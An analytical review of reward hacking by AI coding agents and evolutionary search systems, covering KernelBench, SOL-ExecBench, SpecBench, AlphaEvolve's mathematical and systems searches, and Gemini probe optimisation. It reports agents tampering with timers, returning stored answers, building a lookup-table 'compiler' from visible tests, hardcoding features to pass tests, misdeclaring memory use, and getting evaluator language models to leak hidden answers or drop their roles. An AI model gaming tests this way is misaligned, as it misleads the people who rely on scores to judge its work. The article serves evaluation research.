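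According to the appendix to *SpecBench* (2026), which reprints the study, a kernel counted as reward hacking if its public speed-up was above 1.0 and its private speed-up was 1.0 or less, or if the private test failed. The researchers mention exploits such as disabling gradients, which a model needs in order to learn, or handling only a narrow range of input sizes.

A kernel could meet the same definition even if the agent didn't cheat. Suppose an operation takes 2% of the training time and a new kernel makes it 1.5 times as fast. Training then speeds up by less than 0.7%, and a small timing error could hide the gain. KernelBench also doesn't require kernels to compute gradients, so a kernel could do everything its task required and still fail in training. The 73.8% therefore measures how often the public score was misleading, not how often an agent cheated.

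On KernelBench, the abstract reports that the rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, but the introduction describes these figures as the gap between success on the public test and success on the private one. That might explain why 57.8% is well below the overall rate of 73.8%. Under either description, the public score became less reliable as the search went on.

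Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer searches shift from real improvements towards exploiting the test. Some of the rise in misleading gains could simply be because more tasks had a public gain of any kind by step 100. If three quarters of public gains were misleading throughout, the share of tasks with a misleading gain would still rise from 26% to 58%, because the share with any public gain rose from 35% to 77%.

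Asking the agents to check themselves, while the search still selected for the public score, had mixed results. When the model reviewed the search after every new best score, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews at random steps helped on KernelBench when each step had a 15% chance of review, but not at 10% or 20%.

### Repairs to KernelBench

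Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a revised version of the benchmark. One problem with the original was that dozens of tasks finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could exceed the time spent on the work itself. If starting the kernel took 0.010 of a task's 0.013 milliseconds, a kernel that did the actual work twice as fast would appear only 1.13 times as fast. The developers resized the tasks so that each would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The task for ReLU, a simple operation, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

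Other tasks barely tested correctness. METR had re-evaluated KernelBench and excluded more than 40 of its tasks, some because the right answer hardly depended on the input. One type of task applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and then took the average. The average of n such shares is always 1/n, so agreement with the reference program did not show that a kernel had done the calculation. In other tasks, all the outputs were smaller than the error the test allowed. The developers repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced the ones they could not fix. They kept some that METR had flagged, arguing that real programs contain the same operations.

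They also added a tool that draws inputs from several probability distributions, because a kernel that is correct for typical values can be wrong for extreme ones. The tool is optional, and the tasks still use normally distributed inputs by default.

These changes make legitimate kernels easier to compare, but they are less effective against kernels that exploit the scoring. The lab had seen kernels that did no work, kernels that the submitted program never called, and submissions that used an existing library to do the task. Whenever it closed a loophole, models found new ones that were often harder to detect. Other researchers have since automated this cycle of finding and closing loopholes on KernelBench. The lab recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, even after all the automatic checks. Qu and colleagues cite a stricter re-evaluation of KernelBench in which the best model's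 speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means its kernels were slower than PyTorch.

### Checking a speed against the hardware

A chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second. These limits set a minimum time, which can be calculated, for any kernel that does all the required work. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on NVIDIA's H100 chip, using two bytes per number.

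- Calculation: the product takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip can do about 990 trillion per second, so this takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- Data: reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The two can overlap, so the larger figure is the shortest possible running time. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds for this product, no kernel could be more than about 1.45 times as fast, and a claimed 100-fold speed-up would have to be an error.

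Lin and colleagues, at NVIDIA, built this comparison into the score of SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark of 235 problems from 124 AI models. "SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the hardware limit. If T_b is the running time of an optimised baseline, T_SOL the limit and T_k the kernel's time, the score is

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)].

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a kernel scores 0.5 at 100 microseconds, 0.67 at 75 and 1 at 50. Unlike a speed-up, the score also shows how much room for improvement is left. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the limit.

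A time of 20 microseconds would give a score of 2.5, which should be impossible. Lin and colleagues treat such a result as a reason to review both the kernel and the limit, because the limit can be wrong. Their software calculates the limit from the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so a legitimate kernel might beat it by exploiting repeated data. Qu and colleagues infer from their own results that the public website caps scores at 1. If so, an impossible time would earn full marks unless somebody reviewed it.

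A large speed-up can be legitimate if the baseline is slow. Qu and colleagues' kernels ran at least 100 times as fast as the baseline on 2 of 209 problems. Comparing a kernel's time with the limit won't catch one that skips part of its work but still runs slower than the limit. In the matrix example, a faulty kernel that took 0.15 milliseconds could be mistaken for an excellent one.

### Rejected kernels and the ones that still pass

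SOL-ExecBench therefore has other safeguards. Each submission runs in its own process, so it can't affect later ones. The evaluator fixes the chip's clock speed, clears its cache before every timed run and supplies fresh copies of the inputs. It checks correctness in several random trials, and an LLM judge reads the code for signs of cheating. Before releasing the benchmark, Lin and colleagues ran an optimising agent on every problem and removed any where it could score well by exploiting an ambiguous definition.

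These checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, from Lin and colleagues' own agents. Of these, 259 used lower-precision arithmetic than the problem called for, 134 tampered with the timing functions, 100 did work that the timer didn't record, and 67 returned stored answers. The totals include only what the checks caught. The lower-precision count also depends on a judgement about accuracy, since Lin and colleagues allow lower precision in some problems if the results stay within a tight tolerance.

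The safeguards also disadvantage some kernels that don't cheat. To prevent hidden work, the evaluator forbids running several streams of operations at once, although this can legitimately save time. Lin and colleagues accept this drawback because they expect it to matter little for the large calculations in language models.

Some kernels pass every official test and are still wrong. When Qu and colleagues tested extra input sizes and extreme values, one kernel that had passed at every official size produced numbers too large for its format. They dropped it, and their best speed-up on that problem fell from 1.62 to about 0.48. On another problem, the fastest kernel used low-precision arithmetic whose rounding errors grew on larger inputs. Correcting it reduced the speed-up from 5.73 to 4.17, but the search continued from the corrected version and reached 15.20. A search that scored kernels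 only on the official tests and speed would have kept the faulty kernel as its best and might have built on it.

### Selecting agents by scores they cannot see

A search can also select among agents, because the software that directs an agent is code that another agent can rewrite. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), also at Weco AI, gave each version of an agent a set of tasks in machine learning, heuristic algorithms and agent design. The agent saw only public scores while it worked. The search accepted a rewritten agent only if the solutions that agent chose scored better on private data than those of the best agent so far. One run lasted eight days, tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

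The selection did not involve kernels. Srikanth and colleagues later tested the agents on 38 combinations of a KernelBench kernel and a training program, using much the same comparison as the earlier Weco study. The rate of reward hacking was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the version that the search accepted at step 47 and 32% for the final version, accepted at step 85. The company's own agent, which people had developed over two years, had a rate of 39%.

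The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is only three cases and could easily be chance. The fall from 21 to 12 is less likely to be chance, but it comes from a single run, and results may be related if the same kernel appears in several combinations. The rate would also fall if the later agents found fewer isolated speed-ups of any kind.

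If the fall is real, it doesn't contradict the rise from 26.4% to 57.8%. In the earlier study, the agents kept whatever raised a score they could see. Here, an agent that overfitted its public scores would tend to do worse on the private ones, and the outer search would reject it. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that a hidden evaluation will score each solution and an instruction to prefer robust approaches. Srikanth and colleagues have not established which changes reduced the reward hacking.

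Private scores can't remove the problem, since the outer search optimises them and may eventually find their faults. One scoring script failed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a sign that the search repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but it also shows that an agent's code could change how the evaluator graded it.

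### Does measurement limit the search?

CompoundingKernel, a system from Amazon, ran more than a thousand agents at once on SOL-ExecBench. By 11 November 2026, it ranked first on three of the benchmark's public leaderboards, and the benchmark's website had accepted a kernel for each of the 235 problems. The agents never saw official scores and relied on the team's own tests and timings.

Qu and colleagues conclude that the speed of reliable measurement limits a search of this size, and that adding agents would not help by itself. Early in the run, about five requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each request reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling on another processor. After the team moved compilation out of the reserved period and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many kernels per hour on the same GPUs.

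A second comparison supports the same conclusion. On 38 problems, the team compared a search directed by a language model with one that followed a fixed rule. In equal time, the model-directed search made 2.4 times as many correct attempts and did better on 35 problems. It did better on only 15 when both searches had made the same number of attempts.

This is good evidence that faster measurement helped, but Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the limit by varying the number of agents. Their results are also stronger evidence about the speed of measurement than about its reliability. After the team streamlined the extra robustness checks, only 2.6% of kernels went through them, although these included about 95% of the new best kernels, where an error would do the most damage. Of the new bests checked, 95.9% passed.

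The team's own evaluator had faults too. For a time, it accepted kernels that had run on only some of the required inputs, and several best scores fell after the team fixed this. For roughly the first third of one search, the kernels that led to its eventual best one timed several versions of themselves on first use and kept the fastest. Programmers often do this legitimately, but the team classed it as reward hacking and later banned it. Removing it reduced that kernel's speed by 6%.

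Because the evaluator's score defines progress, more measurements would only have reinforced such errors until someone noticed them. Reading the code is unlikely to be enough, because the final kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and Qu and colleagues say that people can't audit them as fast as the agents write them.

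## Large programs built against visible tests: SpecBench

Reading the code becomes even less practical when an agent writes a whole compiler or database. The owner depends almost entirely on tests, which the agent can usually see while it works. SpecBench, a benchmark from May 2026, measures how misleading such tests can be. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The reference parser has about 1,500 lines of code, and the reference kernel has 110,000.

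Each task comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature by itself. A second, hidden set of tests combines those features, as real users would. The developers say the hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that follows the specification should pass both sets.

### A database whose parts don't work together

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. Suppose a user wants a list of the departments with more than ten employees. The database has to do three things in order:

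1. JOIN matches each employee with a department and produces a combined table.
2. GROUP BY collects the rows of that table by department name.
3. HAVING drops the groups with ten or fewer rows.

Agents often wrote separate code for each command, and each piece passed its own visible test. The GROUP BY test, for example, used only a single stored table. In the full query, the GROUP BY code can't find the department names because they are in the table that JOIN has just produced. A sound design would keep one shared record of the available columns and pass it from step to step.

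One database of this kind passed all of its visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. SpecBench's main measure is the difference,

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate,

which is 65 percentage points here. A small gap is good news only if the visible score is high, because a program that does nothing fails every test and has a gap of zero. The developers also caution that the hidden tests are finite, so even a program that passes all of them may have faults.

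### Program size and model strength

The developers did about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source tool that can run models from many companies. Every frontier agent came close to the maximum on the visible tests. Weaker models scored about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden tests. Comparing the models on visible scores alone would have missed most of the difference between them.

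Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one result in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the abstract gives 28). That is about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. But the fitted line has an R² of only 0.21, so size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The line also describes the worst results, so the typical gap may grow more slowly.

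The programming language may also explain some of the trend. Seven of the nine tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines use Python, while eight of the nine with 25,000 or more use C and the other uses Go. In C, unlike in Python, programmers have to manage memory themselves, and a small mistake can crash the whole program.

Time limits may also matter. Agents had 10 minutes for each step, or 20 for compilers, and one of the search methods usually finished in two to four hours. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to recreate a program of about 16,000 lines, according to Epoch AI. The model may have seen the original in training, which would have made the job easier. Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode when The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* appeared, but even with long runs it scored only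 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. An agent that lacks the time or ability to finish a large program may leave the features unconnected without trying to game the tests.

### What more searching did

SpecBench compares three ways of searching for a better program. AIDE builds a tree of versions, in which the agent writes several drafts and then debugs or improves the promising ones. The Ralph loop revises a single program repeatedly, always continuing from the latest version. Autoresearch also revises a single program, but it continues from the version with the best score on the visible tests.

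The developers work at Weco AI, which created AIDE, so they were comparing their own method with two others. The results do little to promote AIDE, since the choice of method affected the gap less than the choice of model did, and the most extreme exploit they describe came from an AIDE run.

Always keeping the revision with the best visible score sometimes prevented a large rise in the typical gap, but the gap never disappeared. This makes sense because the rule can reject a revision that breaks a visible test but doesn't take the hidden tests into account. Extra steps didn't remove the gap either, since they gave agents both more time to improve genuine programs and more chances to find a way around the tests. These results are weaker evidence of amplification than the rise in misleading gains over 100 steps of kernel optimisation in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*.

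As in the earlier example with random errors, a gap can widen while the selected programs get better. To tell whether selection made the programs worse, one has to look at the hidden score alone.

In one run on the C compiler task, it did get worse. Early on, Codex had written a genuine compiler. Later, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler already on the machine, and stored the results in a table. Its new "compiler" calculated a fingerprint of each program it received, looked it up in the table, and produced code that printed the stored answer.

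| Program | Lines | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE discarded a partly working compiler in favor of the lookup table because the table had the higher visible score. Keeping the highest-scoring version at every step would not have helped, since a genuine compiler would have had to pass more than 97% of the visible tests to replace the table.

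The case shows that selection can cause this kind of loss, but it is a single run. The developers found that deliberate exploits were rare. Neither extra steps nor the search method had a consistent enough effect to support a general claim that more search makes programs worse.

### Gaming or honest failure?

SpecBench's developers call the whole gap reward hacking. But when they inspected programs by hand, they found far fewer with deliberate exploits than with features that didn't work together or unusual cases that weren't handled. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects that the measure therefore mixes hacking with simple failure.

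A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose each feature of an honestly written program works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The program passes 95% of the tests that need one feature but only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the tests that need five at once, a gap of 18 points. With ten features per test, the gap is 35 points. If larger programs have more features to combine, the gap will grow with program size even when no agent is gaming the tests.

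Kezendirane illustrates the problem with three scripted runs of a simpler task, in which an agent checks six orders against delivery records. In all three, the agent's visible score is 100% and its true progress is 50%. In the first run, it works through every order and makes honest mistakes on three. In the second, it marks three unfinished orders as complete, and in the third it deletes three from the list. Because the gap is the same in every run, the only way to tell them apart is to undo the suspicious action and recalculate the visible score. The score drops to 50% in the second and third runs, while the first contains no such action to undo.

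A similar check works on software. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programmers could reuse. The 222 tests operated a small demonstration app, which was supposed to use the library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests while they worked, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. In seven of those 12, the final code passed 221 or 222 tests, but the agent had written at least one of four main features directly into the demonstration app, and the library's own version was missing or unused.

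To confirm this, Ma and colleagues switched off parts of the library and ran the tests again. In one run with a perfect score, disabling the code for resizing columns affected none of the 29 resizing tests. In another perfect run, where the app really used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. The six runs without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which scored between 148 and 189. Selecting for the highest score would have favored several programs with unusable libraries over these six.

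The lookup-table compiler would fail an even simpler check, which is to add a blank line to a test program. This changes the program's fingerprint, so the table no longer contains it, whereas a genuine compiler would give the same result. The SQL database would pass this kind of check because its separate commands work and no part of it depends on recognising the tests. It is still incomplete, which its visible score doesn't show.

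The pattern across models also suggests that much of the gap is honest failure. The developers found that the weaker models, which have the larger gaps, wrote fewer genuine solutions and more programs with unconnected features, rather than the many exploits one would expect if gaming accounted for most of the gap. The number of hidden tests a program fails is less informative about whether the failure was honest. When Gabor and colleagues reviewed short programs that had passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones, the honest attempts had each failed only one hidden test, but in a large program, one missing connection between features can cause dozens of failures.

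### Adding the missing tests

If agents neglect combinations of features only because no visible test checks them, adding visible tests of those combinations should help. SpecBench tried this in two stages, first adding some tests that combined features and then others about as hard as the hidden tests. It left the hidden tests unchanged.

On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could apparently connect the features once they had a reason to. The task has only 11 hidden tests, though, so the improvement is about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

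The developers attribute the lack of improvement to the difficulty of building combinations of features, but that can't be the full explanation, because an agent that can't build them should also fail the new visible tests. Suppose an agent passes every test of a single feature and 35% of those that combine features, and half of the visible tests now combine features. Its visible score drops to about 68%, which halves the gap from 65 points to about 33 without any change to the program. Where the gap stayed the same, either there were too few new tests to make much difference or the agents passed them in ways that didn't carry over to the hidden tests. The second possibility is closer to gaming, even if no agent stored any answers.

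### A compiler that never trained on these tests

The developers also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program from outside the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it for an Anthropic project earlier in 2026, working against the GCC torture tests, an established suite of over 900 C programs. In a review for Modular, Chris Lattner, who built the widely used Clang compiler, called it a "competent textbook implementation". The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

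Claude didn't use SpecBench's visible tests to develop the compiler, so it could not have been gaming them. SpecBench's developers still count these 14.5 points as reward hacking, arguing that the project had optimised for a different test suite with the same weakness. Nearly all of the failures were programs that break the rules of C, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. GCC rejects these programs, but Claude's compiler accepted them. The torture tests had checked only that it handled valid programs correctly.

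These failures come from an error of omission in the visible tests and have little to do with combining features. Of the compiler task's 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, while the 46 visible ones all cover ordinary features of the language. An agent that built everything else perfectly but did not handle invalid programs would have a gap of 20 points.

The 14.5-point gap may also understate the compiler's weaknesses. About half of the hidden tests (150) came from the same torture suite that Claude had used during development, so for this program they weren't really hidden. If the compiler passed all 150, as its record on the full suite suggests, it passed only about 66% of the rest, a gap of about 31 points.

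SpecBench describes the compiler as having continuous human supervision and concludes that even careful human guidance leaves a gap. Anthropic's account suggests the supervision was less close. The engineer in charge put most of his effort into the tests and feedback so that Claude could orient itself "without me". He warned that the verifier had to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

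## Evolutionary search with AlphaEvolve: numerical checks in mathematics and systems

A nearly perfect verifier is more realistic in mathematics than in software, because mathematicians can often write the intended standard as a formula. For example, if they want the largest shape that can be moved around a corner, a program can calculate the size of each proposed shape. But such calculations are often approximate, and a search can exploit the approximation. Users of AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind coding agent described in the first section, have documented several cases.

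### How AlphaEvolve searches

To find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four, a traditional search starts with a random network and keeps making small changes that improve the score. AlphaEvolve instead changes programs that produce networks. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, using any advice from the user, and the evaluator scores the network that each new version produces.

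According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, searching among programs helps because many elegant mathematical objects can be described in short programs, while the irregular ones where an ordinary search gets stuck often can't.

The drawback is that calling a language model takes far longer than changing one link. In the paper's "search mode", each program therefore runs its own search. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and it receives the score of the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of tested constructions.

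AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, rewrote a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite a file of several hundred lines, and its developers say that thousands of samples are enough. Using fewer samples doesn't weaken the selection, because each sampled program can test many constructions. If 5,000 programs each test a million constructions, the search covers five billion. If one construction in a billion exploits a loophole in the scoring criteria, the search would have a more than 99% chance of finding one, even if the programs tested constructions at random instead of moving towards higher scores.

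### A function that is positive wherever anyone looks

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One such fault was checking a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, at only a finite number of points.

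A small example shows what can happen. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at 1, is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The evaluator checks the sign at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Consider

f(x) = 1 − A·sin²(10πx).

The sine is zero at all eleven checkpoints, so f equals 1 there for any A. The value of f is 1 − A halfway between adjacent checkpoints and 1 − A/2 on average overall.

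| A | Value at every checkpoint | Lowest value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | −9 | −4 |

Only the first function is valid, but the evaluator accepts all three and prefers the last. A search could go on raising A forever.

Twice as many checkpoints would catch these functions, but not ones that oscillate twice as fast. Random checkpoints are harder to evade, though 1,000 of them would still miss a dip that covers a thousandth of the interval 37% of the time. A limit on steepness makes it possible to guarantee that a function is never negative. If the slope never exceeds L and the checkpoints are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most Lh/2 below its value at the nearest checkpoint, so a function that is at least Lh/2 at every checkpoint can't be negative anywhere. This test also rejects some valid functions. With A = 0.9 the function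 never falls below 0.1, but its slope reaches 28, so the test would reject it until the checkpoints were about 0.007 apart.

The researchers had similar trouble with the first problem they tried. The goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, and the score was the smallest overlap over all shifts between 0 and 1, adjusted for the function's size. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always arrived at a highly irregular one that the numerical integration measured inaccurately, giving an impossibly high score. Other mathematicians had already proved that the true value can't exceed 0.411, so any higher score had to be an error. An error that turned 0.36 into 0.40 would have been harder to notice, because it would have looked like a new record.

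The researchers say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width, which had worked well on related problems. This restriction would also allow an exact check. As one step function slides past another with the same step width, their overlap changes linearly between a finite number of shifts, so its lowest value must occur at one of those shifts. For arbitrary functions, the same check could miss lower values between the shifts it tests.

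### Scores that guide the search

An evaluator also has to help the search make progress. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a continuous score based on distances worked better than a count of the touching cylinders. A count would have scored a near miss no higher than an arrangement that was far from a solution.

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve placed a fixed number of spheres, and the evaluator added up the overlaps. This total was a proxy, because an arrangement could score very close to zero without being valid. A total of exactly zero would have meant a valid arrangement, but rounding usually made that unattainable. The researchers relied instead on mathematical results that turn an arrangement with a total below about 10⁻²⁰ into an exact one. This allowed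 them to raise the record in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* also warns that the search can settle on trivial solutions. A large enough penalty can prevent this, as in the paper's treatment of Problem 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one uncovered square in each row and column of an n × n grid. The evaluator counted the tiles and added 1 for each missing or surplus uncovered square in any row or column. For n = 36, an easy method uses 70 tiles and the minimum is 45. A single tile over the whole grid leaves no uncovered square in any of the 36 rows or 36 columns, so it scores 1 + 72 = 73, worse than both. With a penalty of 0.5, it would have scored 37, better than any valid answer.

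### Optimal on perfect squares

The olympiad prompt asked for a program that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested programs only on perfect squares, such as 36. For these sizes the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, and AlphaEvolve produced programs that achieved it for every perfect square. For other sizes, one of these programs was only sometimes optimal.

Only 45 of the sizes from 1 to 2025 are perfect squares, and the best construction for them differs slightly from the one best for all n. Selection therefore gave no advantage to a program that found the general method, regardless of the prompt's instructions. The olympiad problem concerned only n = 2025, which is 45², so the test was adequate for finding that construction. Contestants also had to prove that fewer tiles would not suffice, which AlphaEvolve could not attempt.

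### A language model inside the evaluator

In another experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to guess a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to see the function's value at a point, or to ask a simple question of a language model that had been given the function. Testing each program on about a hundred functions took hundreds of calls to this model, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap one. They had told the model not to reveal the function, but it sometimes did. Soon the highest-scoring programs were the ones that got the model to reveal the function fastest.

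The researchers then limited the model's answers to yes or no and treated any other reply as yes. This closed the leak, but the model still got many answers wrong, especially for complicated functions.

Wrong answers from models used in scoring can also encourage exploitation. In one logic puzzle, cheap models played characters who lie or tell the truth. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood the questions. The search then found wordings that made the models abandon their roles, and these earned the full $110. The evaluator had underrated a correct solution, and manipulating the models was the most effective way to make up the difference.

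### From a high score to an established result

Some constructions are easy to check completely, which leaves no gaps in the check to exploit. For one problem, AlphaEvolve's answer was a list of 15 pairs of numbers, and the evaluator tried all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of yes-or-no choices, one for each pair.

The moving sofa problem is harder because it involves continuous motion. It asks for the largest flat shape that can pass round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path of shifts and turns. The evaluator started with a sofa that filled the corridor and cut away every part that would hit a wall along the path. If it tested only a few positions, it could miss collisions that occur as the sofa moves from one position to the next, and the sofa would come out too large.

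For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem with two turns, the researchers made the steps between positions very small, divided the sofa into cells and counted only cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84. Even the lower figure was above their estimates for two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77. They also tried AlphaEvolve on the flat version, where it came within 0.02% of the best possible area, which a recent proof has established.

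For results that should hold for infinitely many cases, the researchers compared the scores with a formula. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Here the coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p, so a three-dimensional space has p³ points. The evaluator measured AlphaEvolve's constructions for many primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived a formula for the size, and the researchers checked it against the measured sizes. One construction gives

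p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and a direct count of the published construction gives the same number.

Agreement for a few primes is good evidence but usually not proof. Two different cubic formulas can agree at three values at most, so four matches would prove the formula if the size were known to follow a cubic formula, but that also has to be proved. To be certain, the researchers had another system, AlphaProof, turn one of Deep Think's proofs into a formal proof that a computer could check. A formal proof still guarantees only the statement that someone formalised.

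In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the measured sizes, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

### Caching rules that used too much memory

Engineers have used similar searches to improve computer systems, where the score often comes from a simulator. A cache stores some data for quick access, and when it is full, a rule determines what to remove. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had Claude Opus 4.5 write such rules in a fifty-round evolutionary search. The evaluator measured how much better each rule did than removing the oldest item.

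The search produced apparent improvements of 3% to 5.1%, but these came partly from extra memory. Each rule must declare how many bytes of metadata it keeps for each stored item, and the simulator uses that figure to check whether another item fits. Several rules declared 16 bytes but used up to 40. This could let the cache hold 11% more items than it should if each item were 200 bytes, but only 0.6% more if each were 4,096 bytes.

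The paper also reports an improvement of 1.2% to 13.66% for the best rule after the researchers corrected the declarations by hand. The two ranges can't be compared closely enough to show how much of the original gain was false.

The evaluator missed other faults because it ran only part of the code. In a second experiment, with a more capable coding agent, one of the best rules contained an error that could corrupt memory. The error was in the code for removing a particular item on request, which the tests never ran.

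Dwivedula and colleagues responded by limiting what the model can write. In their framework, Vulcan, the model writes only a small function that makes a decision, such as how to rank the items in a cache. It must use a restricted language that allows no direct memory access or infinite loops. Code written by people keeps the records, so the function can no longer misstate its memory use.

An overly tight limit would have removed the benefit of searching. When the researchers let the model choose only among eight items that a standard rule had already picked for removal, the result was barely better than the standard rule. Vulcan's looser limits did not seem to make its results worse. On a different task, deciding when to rent cheap but unreliable cloud computers, its rule saved 1.7 times as much as one from an unrestricted search with the same budget. But the language guarantees only that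 a rule runs safely, and how well the rule works in practice still depends on how closely the simulator and its test cases resemble real users' systems.

### Lucky scores in a search for Gemini's probes

Noise in the score was the main difficulty when Google used AlphaEvolve to improve its safety probes. These probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. The search scored each design on one set of data, and the researchers kept other data for testing.

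The new designs improved less on the test data than in the search's own scores. A probe's quality depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, and the researchers think that a large early improvement came from selecting lucky starts. Even if all 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best would score about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. The researchers reduced the noise by training each design from several random starts, since averaging four scores, for example, would halve it.

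The search produced a better probe, with a weighted test error of 2.53% in the final comparison, down from 3.53% for the type of probe AlphaEvolve started with. The researchers' own designs did about as well. However, the search had received feedback on some long prompts of a kind that the main comparison reserved for testing, so the test data were not entirely separate. Kramár and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the new design also did well with a different model and other data.

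They also saw outright reward hacking when they used AlphaEvolve to write prompts for testing the model's defences. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so the search began to favour prompts that crashed the server. Counting a missing response as a failure largely solved this. They advise starting with small searches and tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise.

### Does a longer search find the better method?

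Randomness also makes it hard to compare search methods. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary methods, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each method 40 times per task, with 200 rounds per run, whereas published comparisons often rely on a single run.

The ranking depended on the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, EvoX ranked last after one run but first when the researchers kept the best of 40. The best way to divide a budget also varied by method. With a tenth of the full budget on another task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The final rankings are uncertain because each method's best-of-40 score comes from one lucky run, and another 40 runs might produce a different order.

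One task had a faulty evaluator. A program had to schedule three workloads of 100 database transactions each, and its score was 1,000,000 / (1 + total time). The evaluator checked the schedule for duplicate transactions but not for missing ones.

| Method | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |

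The only one of these programs that scheduled every transaction ranked last. Oved and colleagues see this as a further argument for many runs, since a study with one or three would rarely have exposed the fault. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs scheduled a single transaction per workload. Three runs chosen at random would include at least one of these 15% of the time, and ten runs 44% of the time. But extra runs only make such a program more likely to get the top score, and someone still has to inspect it and notice that it leaves out 297 transactions.

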